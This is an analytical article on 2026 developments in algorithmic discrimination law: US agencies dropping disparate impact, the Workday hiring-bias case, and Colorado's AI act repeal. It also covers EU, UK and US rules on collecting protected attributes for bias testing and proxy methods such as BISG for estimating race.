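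In housing, the change is still a proposal. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote a three-step test for disparate impact into its regulations in 2013, altered it during Trump's first term and restored it in 2023. HUD (2023) noted that it had always used a three-step approach and that in 1994 it had joined the Justice Department and nine other agencies in recognising disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove the regulations altogether. According to *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, from the association of state housing finance agencies (NCSHA), HUD's reason is that courts, not an agency, should interpret the Act. HUD had not finalised the proposal by late April (Lehman, 2026, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*) and does not appear to have done so since. It has, however,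 already withdrawn guidance documents on disparate impact (National Apartment Association, 2026, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and since 21 July 2026 the regulation has no longer recognised disparate impact. A lender still may not use a neutral criterion as a deliberate stand-in for race. Courts can disagree with the Bureau's reading of the Act, but even then a lender that relied on the regulation might escape liability, because the Act protects creditors who follow the Bureau's rules in good faith.

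In early August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* summarises the agency's view that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account.

The EEOC has moved more slowly. In July it sought to end the annual workforce demographic reports that tens of thousands of private employers have had to file for 60 years, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. By then it had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, for review. Law360's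 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the agency as close to withdrawing them, but it does not seem to have done so yet.

### Is disparate impact liability constitutional?

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) sets out the legal case against the Uniform Guidelines. The opinion, requested by the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, concludes that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC applies them. The office is part of the Justice Department, and the executive branch treats its opinions as binding.

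The Constitution forbids the government to treat people differently by race without an exceptionally strong reason, but it does not promise equal results. The office argues that disparate impact law pushes employers to treat people differently by race in order to equalize results. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that might be liable for the disparity has a reason to reduce it. It might drop a test because too few minority candidates pass, as New Haven did with a firefighters' exam in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2009, or it might quietly fill quotas. In the office's view, the employer acts because of race in either case, and the government may not push a private employer to do what the government could not do itself.

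The office also relies on two Supreme Court decisions. In a 2015 housing case, the Court warned that imposing liability for a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office would read Title VII the same way, which would make disparate impact a means of exposing hidden intent rather than a separate kind of wrong.

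It proposes three corrections:

- **Business necessity.** An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related.
- **Causation.** The claimant must plausibly allege from the start, and later prove, that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
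- **Alternatives.** The claimant must prove that another practice would be equally effective, taking its cost into account. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

On this reading, the Uniform Guidelines require far too much of employers. When a selection procedure has an adverse impact, they generally call for the employer to validate it, for example by showing that scores correlate with important parts of the job. The office counts 19 to 34 "essential" items that an employer must document, depending on the type of validation study.

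The change would be drastic for algorithms. Training finds whatever correlates with the chosen outcome, so almost any model trained to predict a sensible outcome would count as rational. The claimant would also have to prove causation and a better alternative, often without having seen the model. The office does not discuss the provision that lets a court treat a process as a single practice when its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

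Fourteen state attorneys general dispute both the constitutional argument and the reading of the statute in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They say the law has only ever prohibited unjustified disparities, where a practice shuts people out unnecessarily and less harmful options exist, so an employer with a sound test can keep it and does not need a quota. They agree that looking at effects can expose disguised intent, but say it also reaches unconscious prejudice and removes pointless barriers, which benefits everyone.

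An employer can respond to a disparity without engaging in racial discrimination. For example, it can replace a useless test with a better one and apply the new test to every applicant alike. In the 2015 case, the Supreme Court accepted that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, and said that being aware of race does not by itself make such efforts unlawful.

The attorneys general add that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite an act of Congress, and the text of the 1991 amendment gives them considerable support. Congress said it was codifying business necessity as the Supreme Court had explained it in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. It also told courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The office still cites *Wards Cove* for its strict view of alternatives, along with a 1988 opinion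 that only four justices joined. Its list of presumptively job-related requirements includes high school diplomas and aptitude tests, much like those the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office answers that the facts of *Griggs* suggested intent, whatever the lower courts found, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and then introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect.

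The attorneys general seem to have the stronger reading of what Congress wrote in 1991. The constitutional question is much more open, because the Supreme Court has just narrowed the Voting Rights Act in the way the office wants to narrow Title VII.

### What the agencies cannot repeal

The office's opinion binds agencies but not judges, and the guidelines it attacks never bound judges either. Whether an individual can still bring a disparate impact claim depends on the statute:

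| Statute | Whom it binds | Can an individual sue for disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers | Yes, under the 1991 amendment |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employers | Employees can; courts disagree about job applicants |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employers, among others | Yes, if a selection criterion tends to screen out disabled people |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, mortgage lenders and others | Yes, under the 2015 ruling |
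| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Uncertain; the Supreme Court has never decided, and Regulation B now excludes it |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal money | No, since 2001 |

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas non-profit had complained that the state approved tax credits for low-income housing mostly in Black neighbourhoods. The Department of Housing and Urban Development cannot undo that holding by deleting its regulations. But the court also required "robust causality" between the policy and the disparity, and told judges to leave defendants room to pursue valid interests.

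If the loans in the running example were mortgages, a rejected applicant from an ethnic minority could therefore still sue under the Fair Housing Act. For car loans, she would have to persuade a court that the Bureau had misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or rely on state law. A job applicant has to complain to the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can go to court once the agency closes her complaint. She loses an investigator who could demand the employer's data at no cost to her.

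Some states, by contrast, have applied discrimination law to automated tools. The California Attorney General's Office reminds businesses in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) that state and federal protections remain in force. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and they make whether an employer tested for bias relevant to a claim. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, the same month as the Justice Department's repeal. These rules address automated tools and apply to employment, housing, lending and other areas. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected attributes.

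### *Mobley v. Workday* and the liability of vendors

Employers often buy their screening software, so a claimant has to decide whether to sue the employer or the vendor. Derek Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, alleging in 2023 that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him, as Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

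The federal laws on employment discrimination apply to employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A company that only supplies a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because it takes no part in the decision. She let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

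On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss new parts of the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. This could let people in states with weaker laws rely on California's despite the federal retreat. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants for procedural reasons.

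These rulings allow the claims to proceed without deciding whether Workday discriminated, and they do not bind other courts. Workday calls the claims false and says that its software considers only qualifications, not race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a disparate treatment claim, but not to a disparate impact claim. Even if judges adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's corrections, much of the case would survive, because the office expressly did not address age discrimination and its opinion concerns only Title VII, which does not cover disability.

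A vendor that scores or rejects applicants for its customers therefore risks direct lawsuits from applicants. Its customers remain responsible for their own hiring.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado tried to prevent algorithmic discrimination before anyone had to sue. Its Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers of these systems and organisations using them would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Organisations using the systems would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out regular impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced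 the act.

In his signing statement, Polis objected that the act regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, and he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on the changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the act to 30 June 2026. That December, President Trump singled out the act in an executive order on state AI laws, arguing that it might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the act.

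In May 2026 Colorado's legislature repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law centred on notice, explanation and human review. The act's duty of reasonable care never applied to anyone. The state's ordinary discrimination law still covers decisions made with software, but developers have no separate state duty to look for disparities before a system goes into use.

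## When may an organisation collect protected attributes to test for bias?

Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist job applicants and wants to find out whether it disadvantages ethnic minorities. In the EU, the employer may record applicants' ethnicity only if it has both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9. To test for sex or age bias, it needs only the legal basis.

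### Article 6, and the easier case of sex and age

Article 6 applies to all personal data and lists six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. A private employer would normally rely on legitimate interests. It has to show that its aim is lawful, that it needs the data for that aim, and that the applicants' interests do not outweigh it. Checking a hiring model for discrimination should meet these conditions fairly easily if the employer asks for no more data than it needs and keeps applicants' answers away from recruiters. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official work and would have to rely on a public task laid down in law.

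Article 6 limits the collection even of sex and age. In *Mousse* (2025), the CJEU considered a French railway website that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy a ticket. The court held that selling a ticket did not require this, and that a company cannot rely on a legitimate interest it never told its customers about. An employer should therefore tell applicants that it is asking about their sex to test its model. A ten-year age band will usually work as well as a date of birth.

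If the employer wants to know how the model treats older women of North African origin, the records will include ethnicity, so Article 9 will apply.

### Trying the Article 9 exceptions on a hiring tool

A breach of Article 9 can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so employers have good reason to be cautious. Four of the article's exceptions could plausibly cover a bias test.

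Explicit consent must be freely given, but applicants may suspect that refusing will count against them. The EDPB considers consent problematic in employment for this reason. Consent given through an optional questionnaire that recruiters never see is more likely to be valid, but the results may mislead. Suppose the model shortlists 500 of 1,000 majority applicants and 400 of 1,000 minority applicants, a gap of ten percentage points. If 80% of majority applicants answer, whether or not they are shortlisted, the employer correctly measures their rate as 50%. If 80% of the shortlisted minority applicants answer but only 50% of the others do, perhaps because weaker candidates are warier of the question, the employer counts 320 shortlisted out of 620, or 52%, and misses the gap.

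The employment law exception covers processing that an employer needs for its obligations or rights in that field, but only if EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises it. A ban on discrimination does not clearly authorise employers to record anyone's ethnicity. The Netherlands went further between 1998 and 2004, when it required larger employers to register how many of their staff belonged to ethnic minorities. A collective agreement might authorise something similar for current employees, though it is harder to see how it could cover applicants. A bank could not use this exception to collect such data about its borrowers.

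The exception for research and statistics also needs a supporting law. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, lets researchers process special category data without consent if their interests considerably outweigh those of the people the data is about. A university studying hiring models might qualify. An employer checking its own supplier would struggle to call the check scientific research. It could argue that it is only compiling statistics, but few employers would risk a large fine by relying on that argument.

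Substantial public interest is the most natural exception to use, because preventing discrimination is plainly in the public interest. However, an employer can rely on it only under an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. Until 2026, no EU law that had started to apply gave companies this permission for testing algorithms.

A company that has already been sued may also process the data it needs to defend itself, but this does not help a company that wants to find a problem before anyone sues.

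### Did the GDPR need a new exception?

In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the GDPR prohibits organisations in many circumstances from using special category data to test AI systems. In a 2021 guidance note published by the European Commission, specialists in equality statistics took the more optimistic view that the GDPR permits the collection of ethnic data with proper safeguards. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a statistical office can rely on voluntary answers and national statistics laws, but neither is much use to a company that wants to match ethnicity with its own applicants' scores.

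Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius give arguments for and against changing the law. An organisation can hardly correct discrimination that it cannot see. On the other hand, storing people's ethnicity or religion intrudes on their privacy in itself, and someone may later steal or misuse the data. During the Second World War, Dutch population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews. Companies might also use bias testing as a pretext for collecting sensitive data, and a company that finds a bias might not correct it.

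The strongest argument against a broad exception seems to be that organisations could use bias testing as a pretext for collecting protected attributes, but strict limits on re-using the data would address much of this concern. The objection that success isn't guaranteed is weaker, since it applies to every kind of audit.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

The EU included an exception in the AI Act of 2024, its general law on artificial intelligence. The act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Article 10(5) would have let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) deleted it before it applied and inserted a broader Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July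 2026.

An organisation may use Article 4a only to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation controls and documents their access.
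4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed special category data and why other data would not have been enough.

The employer could probably meet the condition about other data, because testing with invented CVs can show whether changing a name changes the score, but not how its real applicants fare. It would also have to consider methods that avoid recording ethnicity, such as inferring it for the group as a whole or computing the result on encrypted data.

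Strict necessity also limits how many applicants the employer may ask, but the employer has to ask a larger share of them when one group is small. If applicants divide evenly between two groups, 2,000 from each are enough to distinguish a gap between shortlisting rates of 50% and 45% from chance, because the gap is about 3.2 standard deviations. Recording the ethnicity of all 20,000 applicants would then be hard to justify. But if a minority makes up 2% of applicants, even asking everyone yields only about 400 of its members, and the same gap is just under two standard deviations.

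The ban on access by other parties is probably the most awkward condition. The vendor understands the model but has no applicants of its own, and the employer may not share its applicants' ethnicity with the vendor. The employer can run the test itself and send back totals that cover enough people to be anonymous. It is less clear whether the employer may hire an outside auditor. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes contractors who process data on the controller's behalf, but Article 4a refers to "other parties", which the AI Act does not define.

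### Who may test and who must

The permission differs between providers of high-risk systems and everyone else. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the act, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both.

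Article 4a(1) covers providers of high-risk systems. It refers to their duties under Article 10 to examine their data sets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against those biases. The July amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Until then, providers may test for bias in preparation but do not have to.

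Article 4a(2) covers deployers of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council give the example of software that assesses applications for public permits or licences. These organisations must be looking for the same kinds of bias and must meet all six conditions. The paragraph states that it creates no obligation to test:

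| Organisation | Paragraph of Article 4a | Duty to look for bias under Article 10 | Likely legal basis under GDPR Article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a hiring model | 1 | From 2 December 2027 | Legitimate interests; legal obligation once the duty applies |
| Employer that uses the model | 2 | None | Legitimate interests |
| Bank that builds and uses its own credit model | 1 and 2 | From 2 December 2027, as provider | Legitimate interests; legal obligation once the duty applies |
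| Public authority that uses a licensing tool | 2 | None | Public task |

An employer that never uses Article 4a therefore still complies with it. But if the employer has never tested its model, it will find it harder to prove in a discrimination case that the model is a necessary means to the employer's aim.

Article 4a also covers only AI, which the act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A table of points that an official wrote by hand would probably not qualify, and human decisions certainly do not. To compare its model's bias with that of the recruiters the model replaced, the employer may need another exception to record the ethnicity of the people those recruiters assessed.

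### Does an organisation still need a basis in the GDPR?

Article 4a is very unlikely to be a free-standing permission, because its conditions apply "in addition to" the GDPR's provisions. Recital 9 of the amending regulation calls it a "legal basis", but also says that the safeguards ensure compliance with Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, the exception for substantial public interest. Article 4a therefore supplies the law that this exception requires. The organisation still needs a basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. It must also inform applicants and, where the risk is high, carry out a data protection impact assessment.

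Article 2(7) of the AI Act says that the act does not affect the GDPR, but makes a reservation for Article 4a. This reservation makes sense even if Article 4a only adds a new case to the public interest exception, so it does not imply that Article 4a replaces the rest of the GDPR.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' handling of data, took the same view of the Commission's draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They said that all the GDPR's conditions would apply and that data protection authorities should be mainly responsible for supervising this processing.

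The authorities supported the wider permission in principle but wanted it to be narrower than the Commission had proposed. Processing sensitive data carries risks for the people in the test, but an uncorrected bias may harm many more people once the system is in use, and no list of high-risk systems can include every harmful one. The draft required only that processing by providers of high-risk systems be "necessary", and that processing by everyone else be "necessary and proportionate". The authorities asked for strict necessity throughout, a limit on the kinds of bias covered, and examples of systems outside the high-risk list. They also complained that the word "may" left it unclear whether the wider group would have a duty to look for bias.

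The legislators accepted most of this. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, put strict necessity back into its negotiating text. The final version also limits which biases count, gives the example of permits and licences, and rules out a duty for the wider group. But the authorities had wanted the permission outside high-risk systems to apply only to "sufficiently serious" risks. The final text instead refers to a likely "negative impact on fundamental rights", which could cover much smaller risks.

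National law may still complicate collection. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Article 4a applies directly in France and EU law normally takes precedence, but a French employer might reasonably hesitate to be the first to rely on it.

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which will cover bias detection. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reported in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, but the two bodies do not appear to have adopted one yet. It also quotes Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, who thinks that even with the wider permission "the balance isn't quite right yet".

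### Testing after deployment

A model can become biased after launch, for instance because different people start to apply. The employer in the example is a deployer, which by definition uses a system, so Article 4a(2) must allow at least some testing of systems in use. The paragraph also specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, an effect that occurs mostly after deployment.

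The vendor's position is less clear. Article 4a(1) refers to duties concerning training, validation and testing data, and the AI Act defines testing data as data for evaluating a system before it goes on the market or into service. Article 4a does not mention post-market monitoring, which the act treats as a separate concept. Read literally, Article 4a might give the vendor of a high-risk hiring model less freedom to monitor it in use than the employer that bought it. The vendor could argue that Article 4a(1) allows bias detection "in relation to high-risk AI systems" without a time limit, and that every retrained version needs a new test. This reading is more sensible, but no court has yet confirmed it.

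The deletion rule suits a single test better than continuous monitoring. An employer that checks its model every quarter would be safer collecting a new sample each time and keeping only anonymous totals from earlier samples.

### The proposal to amend Article 9 itself

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 9. This proposal is separate from the one that produced Article 4a and has not become law. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament should settle its own in February 2027. On 3 December, Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* still described the proposal as going through the legislative process.

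The amendment would do little for bias testing. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's version would allow special category data in AI training only if they were there incidentally, not if companies collected them on purpose. Companies would have to delete any such data they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. A bias test usually requires deliberate collection, so the employer would still need Article 4a. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, so the employer could not avoid the GDPR by coding its records either.

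The Council's text would make more difference to Article 6, because it expressly allows companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group Max Schrems founded, calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argues that AI companies' profits would in general prevail over people's privacy, and that the text's safeguards only repeat existing rules. On Cornelißen's narrower reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. noyb's criticism is mainly about training models on old chats and social media posts, and it does not mention Article 4a. A bias test that meets the six conditions would probably pass the balancing test under current law.

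### Britain's standing permission

The UK settled much of this before the EU did. The Data Protection Act 2018 lists equality monitoring as a condition for processing in the substantial public interest. An organisation may process data about ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation if it needs the data to review whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, so that equality can be promoted or maintained. It still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, and a policy document that explains how it complies and how long it keeps the data.

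The condition also bars the organisation from processing the data to make decisions about a particular person, or in a way that is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. If someone objects in writing, the organisation must stop using that person's data within a reasonable time. The restriction on individual decisions could be a problem for a developer who wants to use ethnicity to correct the model itself.

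For a bias test, the British permission is mostly broader than Article 4a. It covers human decisions and simple software as well as AI, and it explicitly allows an organisation to keep equality "under review", which suits continuous monitoring. It does not forbid sharing the data with an outside auditor, though the ordinary data protection rules still apply. It is narrower in that it leaves out political opinions, trade union membership, and genetic and biometric data.

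The Equality Act makes a similar allowance for disability. Employers generally may not ask about an applicant's health before offering a job, but they may do so to monitor the diversity of their applicants.

Northern Ireland makes some monitoring compulsory. Private employers with more than ten full-time staff must record whether employees and applicants come from the Protestant or the Roman Catholic community, and report the figures each year to the Equality Commission. So an employer there that starts using a hiring model already has the data to test it for religious bias.

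### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9. Many state privacy laws treat race as sensitive data, but most of them do not cover data about job applicants, and many exempt banks. The main federal restriction is Regulation B, an anti-discrimination rule that generally forbids lenders to ask credit applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, on the theory that lenders will find it harder to discriminate without this information. The rule also makes it hard for a lender that wants to avoid discrimination to check its own decisions for bias.

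Regulation B makes an exception for certain self-tests. A self-test is a voluntary study that a lender designs specifically to check its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that produces information its loan files do not contain. The lender may ask applicants about their race for this purpose if it tells them they need not answer. Regulators and applicants generally cannot obtain the results or use them against the lender if it takes corrective action whenever the test shows that a violation probably occurred. This protection does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files.

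The July 2026 amendment that removed disparate impact from Regulation B may have weakened this exception. If unequal results alone no longer violate the regulation, a study that looks only for unequal results might not count as a test of compliance. The lender could then lose both the protection and the permission to ask applicants about protected attributes. It could argue that a gap in approval rates helps it find intentional discrimination, which is still illegal.

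For mortgages, by contrast, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders above a certain size to collect and report applicants' ethnicity, race and sex. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the loan officer has to record these from the applicant's appearance and surname. A bank covered by the Act must therefore ask mortgage applicants about their race, though it usually must not ask people applying for car loans. In 2010 Congress also ordered lenders to collect such data for small-business loans, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has repeatedly postponed the requirement.

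Title VII does not forbid employers from asking about race, but the answers can become evidence of discrimination, so employers usually collect them on a separate form that recruiters do not see. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers are expected to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, which lets them calculate the four-fifths ratio.

Private employers with at least 100 employees also file annual workforce reports, which the EEOC proposed in July 2026 to end. These reports count current employees by job type, so they don't cover the applicants a hiring model rejected. The record-keeping rules in the Uniform Guidelines are more useful for testing a model, but the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines would remove those too. Employers could still choose to ask applicants about race and sex, but fewer would have a legal reason to.

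Bias against disabled applicants is harder to test for. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disability before they make a job offer, so most employers cannot test a model for this bias by asking applicants whether they are disabled. The main exception is for affirmative action.

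## Can bias be measured without recording protected attributes?

An American bank that makes car loans generally may not ask applicants their race, but it can estimate race from their names and addresses and use the estimates to check its decisions for bias. An organisation can also ask applicants about protected attributes, keep each person's answers unreadable to everyone, including itself, and compute only the totals for each group.

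### Estimating race from a name and an address

American lenders and regulators mostly use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of research on health care. It starts with how people with a given surname describe their race in the census, then adjusts for where the applicant lives using Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

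Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in area g, and the sum covers all groups.

According to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained its version, 73% of Americans named Smith are non-Hispanic white. About 22% are Black. Suppose a loan applicant named Smith lives in an area with 600 Black adults, 300 white adults and 50 others. With rounded national totals, and three groups instead of the usual six, the calculation is:

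| Group | Share of Smiths | Adults in the area | Adults in the country | Area's share of the group, per million | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73% | 300 | 157 million | 1.91 | 1.39 | 22% |
| Black | 22% | 600 | 27 million | 22.2 | 4.89 | 77% |
| Other | 5% | 50 | 50 million | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1% |

Based on surname alone, an applicant named Smith has an estimated 22% chance of being Black. Based on area alone, the estimate for this applicant is 63%. Combining the two raises it to 77%, because Black people make up 22% of Smiths but only about 12% of American adults.

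The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. That is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces the error by adding voter file data on where each surname occurs. The census list also omits surnames with fewer than 100 holders, which belong to about 10% of the population, and the CFPB left those people out of its analysis. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that many of the missing surnames belong to minorities.

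The CFPB relied on BISG in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million. Republican staff in the House of Representatives called the method "junk science". The Bureau has since stopped using disparate impact analysis, but Financial Services Perspectives (2026) advises lenders not to abandon it, because they can still be liable under other laws.

### How estimated race distorts the measured gap

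A lender can use BISG probabilities to label each applicant with the most likely group, often only if the probability passes a threshold, or to count people fractionally, so that the applicant named Smith counts as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.22 of a white one. With fractional counting, a group's estimated approval rate is the sum of approved applicants' probabilities of belonging to that group, divided by the same sum for all applicants.

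Both can go badly wrong, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, showed with a constructed town. It has a rich neighbourhood with 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The lender estimates race from the neighbourhood alone. The table gives the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, under their two lending policies and one more:

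| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with most likely labels | Gap with fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B: approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A: approves 80% of A and 60% of B in both neighbourhoods | 20 | 8 | 3 |

When the lender decides only by neighbourhood, labelling exaggerates the gap, because the 30 approved members of group B count as members of A and the 30 refused members of A count as members of B. Fractional counting measures the gap exactly in this case. But if the lender treats members of B worse than their neighbours in A, which is the kind of discrimination an audit most needs to find, both methods miss most of the gap, and fractional counting misses more of it than labelling does.

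On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that labelling generally overstated disparities, while fractional counting tended to understate them. The size of the overstatement depended heavily on the threshold.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested the method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The study assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex, then estimated their race with a variant of BISG that also uses first names. The estimates matched the stated race of 81% of voters overall, but they labelled nearly a third of Black voters as white.

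Labelling errors that are unrelated to the outcome shrink the measured gap between groups, because each labelled group includes people from other groups. In this data, 74% of the people labelled Black were Black, and 86% of those labelled white were white. Suppose a lender's labels for groups B and A are as accurate as these labels for Black and white people, respectively, and every error confuses the two groups. If the true approval rates were 40% for B and 65% for A, the lender would measure about 46.5% and 61.5%, and the gap would fall from 25 points to 15.

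But the errors in estimated race are related to premiums. Using self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. If the errors had been unrelated to premiums, mixing the groups would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71. The gap measured with estimated race was instead $3.42, because the method tends to label white people in mostly Black areas as Black, and premiums there are higher for everyone. For Hispanic voters, the method slightly understated the gap, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

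Statisticians can correct some of this if they accept further assumptions. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) assume that a surname does not itself affect the outcome once race, residence and other known characteristics are taken into account. Under this assumption, if people in the same area with different surnames have different approval rates, the difference must come from race. The assumption would fail if, for example, a loan officer reacted to how foreign a name sounds.

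Without such assumptions, the data may be consistent with very different disparities. Under the policy that favours group B, the lender approves 73 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood. If it knows only that 30 of the 100 belong to group B, it could have approved anywhere from 3 to 30 of them. Such an estimate can help a lender decide which of its models to examine first, but it is weak evidence that a ratio is just above or below four-fifths. Xin and colleagues similarly recommend treating such tests as diagnostic, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

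### European law on inferred data

BISG would be difficult to copy in much of Europe because there are no census tables on race to base it on. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics. Researchers have used parents' country of origin instead, but employers rarely know it.

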